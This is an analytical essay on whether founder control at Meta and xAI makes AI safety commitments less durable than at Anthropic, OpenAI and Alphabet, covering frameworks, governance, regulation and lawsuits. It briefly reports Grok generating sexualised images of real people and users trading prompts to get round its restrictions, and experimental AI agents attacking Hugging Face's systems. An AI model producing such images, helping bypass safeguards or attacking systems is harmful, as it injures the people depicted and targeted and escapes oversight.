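xAI has named nobody. In the February 2025 draft it proposed a separate risk owner for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has since kept the title but dropped this division, and it has never said who the risk owners are or whether they can block a release. In the June 2026 version it says that "xAI" determines whether risks are acceptable. For a company under Musk's control, that leaves open the possibility that he decides alone.

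Goldman Sachs can veto early sales of Musk's SpaceX shares, but neither xAI nor Meta has given an outside body a similar veto over the release of a model.

Unclear decision-making authority is common among AI developers, whoever controls them. In 2025, before Meta revised its framework, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. They found that it was generally unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero.

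Version 2 of Meta's safety framework is an improvement in that it at least specifies who is responsible. The same wording would offer more protection at a company whose board could dismiss a chief executive for overruling the risk officer.

### Meta's retreat from open weights

Zuckerberg's own role is much clearer in Meta's change of policy on open weights. When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that openness would make AI safer because more people could examine it, and would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. His commercial reason was that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, since Meta did not make its money by selling access to them.

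Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. A few months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. In February 2025, Meta wrote in version 1.1 of the framework that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with its risk procedures. These statements gave developers good reason to expect more open models but did not guarantee that Meta would release its best ones.

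Mark Zuckerberg changed his emphasis in a public letter on 30 July 2025 about what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. A Meta spokesperson said at the time that the company's position had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models.

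In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without releasing the weights. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. In the framework it published that month, Meta removed the statement that it intended to continue releasing models openly. The framework still describes openness as a benefit and lists open release as one of several options, including closed release in Meta's own products. Later open releases of smaller or older models would only partly restore the access outsiders had in 2024, when they could download Meta's best model.

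The reversal was gradual. Muse Spark came twenty-one months after the essay, and Zuckerberg had warned developers in his letter more than eight months ahead. By comparison, he and his advisers rewrote Meta's content rules in about six weeks and told almost nobody.

The evidence that Zuckerberg led the change is of the highest grade because he signed both the essay and the letter. His stated view also changed before the policy did, as we would expect if founder control matters. Version 2 of Meta's framework opens with his phrase about bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which suggests that the document generally follows his plans, but not that he chose its risk levels.

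Meta had strong commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. It was spending far more on AI than in 2024, and the commercial argument for open release in Zuckerberg's essay would no longer be persuasive if Meta wanted to earn money from the models themselves. Most of its large American competitors already kept their best models closed. Any chief executive might have made the same decision. Zuckerberg's voting control probably mattered more to the original policy, since investors without control might have objected to spending billions on models and then giving them away.

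Keeping the weights closed probably reduced the risk of misuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor undo it. Meta says in version 2 that it will test open models against attackers able to retrain them. With a closed model, Meta can watch for misuse, block users and correct faults after release. The benefit is smaller if another developer releases equally capable weights, because determined attackers can use those instead.

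Closing the model also has drawbacks for safety. Independent researchers can no longer study its internal workings or repeat Meta's tests without Meta's cooperation, so the public has to rely more on Meta's own reports. Meta can also change a closed model more easily. Developers who built on Llama can keep using their copies whatever Zuckerberg decides next, while those who use Muse Spark must accept any new rules Meta sets for it.

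## How developers without a controlling founder have kept their promises

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet (Google's parent company) compete directly with Meta and xAI, but no founder can choose the board alone at any of the three. If founder control makes promises less durable, these companies should have kept theirs longer, or at least changed them with more notice, better reasons and fuller review. Since early 2025, all three have weakened or dropped a prominent promise.

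### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Two of the company's five share classes consist of a single share each. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one of these, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove most of the directors. The other, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust fills four of the seven board seats, which leaves three for the founders.

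No founder can use the Class F share alone. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split the way the public's do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of at least three of the other six founders, and even all seven together cannot choose a majority of the board. So Anthropic has no controlling founder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic still counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

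The founders have 50.1% of the general votes at Anthropic, though Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own only about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and the same share of the votes. The Class F share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust is less powerful than its majority suggests. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Outside shareholders would struggle to defend it in court because they can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they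 have held at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

A vacant seat can also change the balance of votes on a board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei temporarily had the deciding vote.

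When Anthropic made its main reversal in February 2026, its founders had no special votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that a later plan would give the company's leaders such votes for the first time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already existed at the time of the reversal. Its original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), allowed trustees to receive advance notice of certain board decisions that might materially affect the business.

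### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate precautions in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3, which no longer contains that commitment.

The old promise had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it said it might lower its precautions if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent ones. By then the promise depended on what other companies did, but the exception was in a footnote. Williams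 and Freund write that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. If it paused while others did not, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had also given the company a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive precautions or a pause. Both reasons fit the problem of time inconsistency, in which a promise that was easy to make when dangerous models were years away became harder to keep as they approached.

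Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, defended the changes in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text had said the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Anthropic still promises to keep its current protections on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It moved stronger security against theft by governments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

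Under the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. At Meta and xAI, nobody holds a comparable veto. But management writes the report, so it presumably has a lot of influence over whether the case relies on that argument heavily enough to need approval from the board and the trust.

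Anthropic changed the promise through a more demanding procedure than Meta or xAI has described. Under the previous version, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, and the company had to publish a list of differences. Outsiders cannot tell how hard the directors questioned the proposal.

Critics disagreed about the change. Williams and Freund, who had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, disliked it at first but then decided that it was better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company would not follow in practice. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. Anthropic's candour makes the change easier to defend, but people who had relied on the old promise still lost it.

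### OpenAI's foundation and its clause about competitors

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. It has owned 26% of the business since a restructuring in October 2025 and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own standards. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, which makes them harder to drop than a policy on its website.

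The committee can stop a release, which is the clearest veto at any of the five developers, though many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board. Stokel-Walker explains that ordinarily an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release it.

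Altman does not have voting control, but he has been hard to remove. OpenAI's board fired him on 17 November 2023, saying he was not consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who dismissed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety. The episode shows that a chief executive whom employees and investors think the company needs can have some of the security that Zuckerberg and Musk get from their shares.

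OpenAI weakened its safety framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, when a nonprofit board already controlled the business. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI had promised to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after precautions "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower, not "critical", the top level. In the new version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

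This is close to the exception Anthropic already had. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to one another could all lower their standards over time, each pointing to the others as the reason.

OpenAI published the clause with an explanation and a list of changes. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this off the list.

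### Alphabet and the weapons pledge

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, mainly through Class B shares with ten votes each, but neither has a majority alone. They gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but stayed on the board, and Brin has since returned to work on AI models. Sundar Pichai runs the company as chief executive, but Page and Brin together could have him replaced, whereas nobody can dismiss the founders who run Meta and xAI.

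In June 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on analysing military drone footage, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out some applications, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles faced a commercial test sooner than most AI promises have. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also lacked some of the certifications it needed, so it might not have won the contract even without the pledge.

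Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post about the new principles, James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on technology that supports national security. They gave no separate argument for dropping the rule on weapons. Google gave no advance notice, and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union complained that employees and the public had had no say.

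Page and Brin did not sign the post, and no public evidence connects them to the decision. Neither founder was running Google when it abruptly dropped its best-known AI promise, with weak reasons and little sign of consultation. Google's employees seem to have been about as surprised as Meta's were four weeks earlier.

Both changes came when American technology companies had strong reasons to please a new administration. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among the companies that had banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

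YouTube, which Alphabet owns, offers a closer comparison with Meta's content rules. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told its reviewers in December 2024 that they could leave up a video in the public interest if no more than half of it broke the rules. The limit had been a quarter, and YouTube had not announced the change. So a large network without a controlling founder in charge loosened its moderation a few weeks before Zuckerberg did, which makes it more likely that Meta would have done something similar under another chief executive. But YouTube changed much less than Meta, because it only widened an existing exception.

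### Amodei's sudden change towards caution

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually takes the most computing power. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend (its alignment). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

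The announcement went further than the company had seemed willing to go a month earlier. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had argued publicly for a slowdown since September. However, letting in evaluators was the only part of that plan that Anthropic had committed to alone.

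Under founder control, company policy can be expected to follow the leader's published opinions. It also did so here, at a company whose leader cannot choose the board, so this pattern is weaker evidence about Meta and xAI. Amodei also wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, so it is unclear what part he and the board each played.

Anthropic's share structure may have made the delay easier. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or remove the directors the trust elects, so they had little power to punish a costly decision. This supports the argument that protection from investors can help a company act cautiously. But a trust and seven founders share the control that provides this protection, so the case doesn't show that one person needs to hold it.

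It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it did not go far enough. He argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement that included China.

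In the same essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old pause commitment at least named thresholds and precautions.

### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

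The ranks exaggerate how far Meta moved. Its grade rose only from a D in the previous edition to a D+, while xAI's fell from a D to an F. Still, two companies under the same kind of control moved in opposite directions within half a year, so founder control doesn't determine how a developer's safety work is going. The panel credited Meta with a more detailed framework and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Meta also answered the institute's survey, as the top three companies did, while xAI did not.

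The grades measure safety practice, not whether a company keeps its promises. A developer can improve its grade by publishing a fuller framework that also drops a promise, as Meta did in April. The institute ranked Anthropic first but urged it to reverse its retreat from the pause commitment.

The governance grades range from a B for Anthropic through a D+ for Meta to an F for xAI. Three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing. The fourth is the company's structure itself, so using the grades to show that structure affects behaviour would be partly circular.

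The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. Of the four, only Meta has a controlling founder. xAI is not on the list, but it had less to abandon and had already softened its promise to shut down a dangerous system.

### The five companies compared

The table sets one main reversal at each of the three companies beside the framework changes at Meta and xAI.

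| Company | Who could choose most of the board | Promise weakened or dropped | How long it had lasted | Notice and reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No single founder; since the listing, the trust | To pause if precautions were not ready (February 2026) | 29 months | No known advance notice; detailed reasons | Board approval required, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | To keep its release standards whatever competitors did (April 2025) | 16 months | No known advance notice; reasons and an incomplete list of changes | Role of the board's safety committee not disclosed |
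| Alphabet | Two founders together | Not to build AI for weapons (February 2025) | 80 months | No advance notice; general reasons | Not disclosed; union said staff had no say |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | To stop developing the most dangerous models (April 2026) | 14 months | List of changes; no reasons | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Musk | Two numerical limits on releases (June 2026) | 10 months | No list of changes; no reasons | Not disclosed |

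How long each promise lasted is poor evidence about ownership. The promises at Meta and xAI lasted the shortest time, as the founder-control argument predicts, but those companies also made their promises later than the others. All four changes to safety frameworks came within fifteen months, between April 2025 and June 2026, as models became more capable and new laws took effect, so a promise made later was bound to have lasted less time.

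The difference in how developers explained their changes is more convincing. Anthropic and OpenAI told readers why they had changed their frameworks, and the official who led Anthropic's revision answered objections at length. Meta listed its changes without giving reasons, and xAI neither listed its changes nor gave reasons. Controlling founders do sometimes explain their decisions, though. Zuckerberg gave his reasons for the content overhaul in a video and for open weights in an essay, and both were fuller than any explanation Google gave about weapons.

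None of the five gave the public much warning. Formal review looks strongest at Anthropic, where the board had to consent, and OpenAI has since given a committee real power over releases. Both companies still weakened their promises, and directors who share management's fear of falling behind do little to prevent that.

Developers other than xAI have also skipped steps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The closest case at xAI, the release of Grok 4 without a report, differed mainly in degree.

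The three companies have no known equivalent of Musk's promise to fix a political answer by the next morning, or of a social network rule that lasted a day. A founder's role is easiest to see in these cases. But Anthropic and OpenAI had no social network of comparable size during these years, so they had fewer chances to make such decisions.

Two other developers add little to the comparison. DeepSeek, a Chinese company mostly owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has published no safety framework, so it has no such promise to break. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would stay open, and it continued to release its models' weights through 2025. That could count as a founder keeping his word, but openness was also winning the company users and attention, so keeping the promise did not yet conflict with its interests. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded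 in 2025, reportedly gave her a board vote that outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Its record is too short to show how she would treat an old commitment under pressure.

That leaves only two controlling founders with a usable record, and they differ in temperament, business and the maturity of their companies. Anything they have in common could be a coincidence. The five companies also influence one another. Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that other developers might use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and Meta published its weaker promise on 7 April, six weeks after that revision. Meta had probably started working on its text before the revision came out, but the two decisions may not be independent.

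Press coverage is also uneven. Reporters and users examine Musk's and Zuckerberg's decisions within hours, partly because both men announce so many of them themselves. YouTube loosened its moderation about six months before the change became public. If less famous executives reverse policies without anyone noticing, the difference between founder-controlled companies and the rest will look larger than it is.

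## What has restrained or reversed founders' decisions

No shareholder vote can remove Zuckerberg or Musk against his will, but regulators, courts and other companies have sometimes made them change their decisions. In the best-documented case, xAI restricted Grok's image tool twice within a week in January 2026 while Musk was still promoting it.

### The January 2026 restrictions on Grok

Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on Monday 5 January, about a week after sexualised images made with Grok began to flood the network. It gave X until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, and on 9 January it limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The limit made users easier to trace but did not ban any kind of image. Virginia's attorney general later argued that it "simply made that generation profitable"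 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Musk responded that Britain wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

Late on 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). xAI said Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, and that it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia had lifted their bans by early February.

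xAI tied part of the change to local law, so it looks more like a response to legal risk than a change of mind about the pictures. But the outcry, the bans and the British investigation all came within two weeks, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. No public document shows whether Musk ordered the restrictions or merely accepted them.

The restrictions only partly worked. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that they openly traded prompts for getting round the limits. xAI replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

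### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed that the British case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding after nine months. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had also found that accounts without proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

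British online safety law has a large gap, because Ofcom can examine how illegal images spread on X but has little power over Grok's own app. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explained that the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate how standalone chatbots create such images. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

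Ofcom can also ask a court to block a site or cut it off from payments and advertising, but only while the site is still breaking the law. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested removing that condition. He also proposed a power to demand interim action in urgent cases, because going through the courts is slow. Under the present rules, a founder can launch a risky feature, withdraw it when people complain and escape a blocking order, though the company may still have to pay a fine.

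The same law requires networks to update their risk assessment before making a significant change to their service. Ofcom is examining whether X did so. xAI had published no procedure for reviewing such a product, so this duty gives outsiders a standard for judging whether the company skipped a step.

European law also requires very large networks to assess the risks of their services. X did not assess Grok in any of three annual reports, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), and one report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. She warned that if the Commission could not enforce the law in a case about child abuse images, it would struggle with more disputed kinds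 of harm.

*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department had asked to support X's legal challenge to an earlier European fine of €120 million (about $137 million), imposed partly over X's blue checkmarks. The fine equals roughly four days of capital spending by Musk's AI business in 2025. Even so, X sent the European Commission a plan for complying with European rules, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

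California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He had apparently not taken the company to court by 23 November, when Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, X and SpaceX. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, including by falsely claiming in January that new restrictions had fixed the tool. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, which could include those January statements.

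French prosecutors may pose a greater threat to Musk himself. Vergnolle cites a March 2026 report in *Le Monde* that they suspected him of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The allegation would be hard to prove, but his votes at SpaceX would not protect him from a criminal charge.

### Lawsuits against Meta

Shareholders once forced Zuckerberg to abandon a plan to strengthen his control. In 2016 he proposed a new class of non-voting Facebook shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth while keeping his voting majority. Investors sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, a few days before he was due to testify. A similar challenge at SpaceX would be much harder today because the company limits shareholder lawsuits.

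States have since changed Meta's treatment of children more than its shareholders have. Besides losing in New Mexico, Meta agreed in August 2026 to a $17 billion settlement with other attorneys general (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The company also agreed to limit how long children can use Facebook and Instagram each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and strengthen age checks and parental controls.

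According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), a court must approve the settlement through a consent judgment, an order both sides agree to. Once the court enters the judgment, Meta will need the court's permission to drop the new protections. That makes the protections far more durable than a policy on Meta's website, which Zuckerberg could change on his own.

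The settlement payment is a weaker restraint. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, calculated that it was 1.17% of Meta's market value. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of the shares, so his part of the loss is about $2.3 billion. The other shareholders, who cannot outvote him, bear the rest.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The lawsuits mostly concern harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition does not cover sexualised images or political bias.

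The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. Such a developer must:

- write and publish a safety framework, put it into practice and comply with it;
- review the framework at least once a year;
- publish any "material modification" within 30 days, with a justification;
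- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

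Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own framework, as xAI did when it released its programming model in August 2025, risked little more than criticism. A similar release today could be illegal if the model were large enough for the law to cover.

But SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. Without anyone's consent or advance notice, the company can publish a looser version, justify it and then comply with that instead. Kydland and Prescott had recommended making rules both easy to check and slow to change, but California adopted only the first recommendation.

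Even the duty to justify changes is of uncertain value. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the law does not define "material modification". The changes xAI and Meta made to their frameworks in 2026 look material by any ordinary meaning, yet neither company publicly explained the main ones. Either might argue that the general remarks in its new framework were enough, and the law sets no standard for an adequate justification.

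California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At its 2025 rate of capital spending, xAI's parent company spends $1 million on its AI business about every 40 minutes. Staff who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue for themselves, but users have no such right.

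Older laws may give the state more power. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after experimental AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state law on unfair competition and nuisance. These laws apply whatever the developer wrote in its framework, so it cannot avoid them by promising less.

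### European rules and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

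Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign, and has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. A fine of that size is more likely to influence a founder's decisions than California's $1 million fine.

xAI's signature may also explain why its June 2026 framework resembled the code so closely. The code asks companies to record how and why they change their frameworks and to give the new version to the Commission's AI Office. xAI may therefore have given regulators reasons that it never gave the public.

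In the United States, Meta and SpaceX have also accepted a non-binding federal check. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. All six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

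That could mean a real change at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's panel had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. An auditor can make it harder for a founder to conceal a broken promise, but the reported terms do not give auditors the power to block a release. A company that pays its own auditor may also choose a lenient one.

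### Advertisers, app stores, customers and staff

Advertisers can withdraw their money much faster than a regulator can finish a case, but they have had limited success in restraining either founder. Musk said he promised a content council for Twitter in 2022 so that activist groups would not drive advertisers away, but the council never met. Large companies stopped advertising on X in November 2023 after he endorsed an antisemitic post. He apologised for the post but told the companies in crude terms to stay away, and X later sued some of its former advertisers.

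Meta is even less exposed to advertiser pressure, because it has millions of small advertisers. More than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook in July 2020 over hate speech. The Information reported that Zuckerberg told staff a threat to a small percentage of revenue would not make Facebook change its policies. The company tightened some rules around that time, but its employees and civil rights groups had also been putting pressure on it.

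Apple and Google can make a stronger threat, since removal from their app stores would cut a company off from most new phone users. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Apple had threatened in 2019 to remove Facebook over posts offering domestic workers for sale. Facebook already knew about the problem, but it took down a large amount of the material only after Apple complained. In January 2026, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Both apps stayed in the stores, and Grok's downloads rose.

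Government customers could have restrained xAI but have mostly rewarded it, and a company that can count on such customers has less to fear from disapproval elsewhere. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although officials had presumably been negotiating it since before the incident. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

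Staff pressure has sometimes changed decisions at companies without a controlling founder. Google's employees helped secure its 2018 pledge on weapons, and OpenAI's helped bring Altman back in 2023. At Facebook, hundreds of employees staged a virtual walkout in June 2020 over Zuckerberg's decision to leave up a Trump post about looting and shooting. Zuckerberg promised to review the relevant policies but kept the post up. xAI released image editing to everyone within weeks of losing three leaders with safety duties.

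Resignations may have more effect on a developer's ability to build models than on its policies. They can also leave the founder with fewer people willing to object, particularly if those who cared most about safety resign first.

### How a founder could bind himself

A founder who wanted people to trust his promises could give someone else the power to enforce them. Musk's purchase of Twitter shows that a contract can do this even when the founder tries to back out. He signed the deal in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July. Twitter sued, citing a clause that let it ask a court to make him complete the purchase. He closed the deal on 27 October, one day before the judge's deadline.

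Twitter's shareholders stood to gain $44 billion from holding Musk to his agreement to buy the company, and the contract specified exactly what he had to do. Safety promises usually have neither that kind of financial stake behind them nor such specific terms. A court would struggle to enforce "We will release only models with acceptable risk," but xAI's old limit of 50% on the MASK test would have been fairly easy to enforce.

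A developer could put such a limit into a contract with a large customer, a charity or a state attorney general, and agree to pay a penalty for breaking it. The other party could enforce the limit, and the founder could not cancel it alone, though he could ask to be released from it. A customer who wanted the next model quickly might well agree, but an attorney general would be harder to persuade. OpenAI's memorandum with California already works roughly this way.

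A regulator can sometimes obtain a promise it can check, even without a contract. In May 2026 X made public commitments to Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content, including faster review of users' reports. The News International reported that X's first quarterly figures met the agreed speed targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed such content.

An independent body with a veto would protect promises too complicated for a contract. It could hold a single special share, like the Anthropic trust's, that carried no profits but required the company to get the body's approval before weakening the safety framework. The body could go to court if the company ignored the veto. But if the veto existed only in a policy, the founder could quickly abolish it. If it was in the charter, he could still vote to remove it unless the charter also required the body's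 consent to that change.

The body would also need its own money and the right to choose its members' successors. Meta's Oversight Board has some of this protection, but its decisions are binding only on individual posts. Zuckerberg has thus already shown that he can give up a little control in a way that is hard to reverse.

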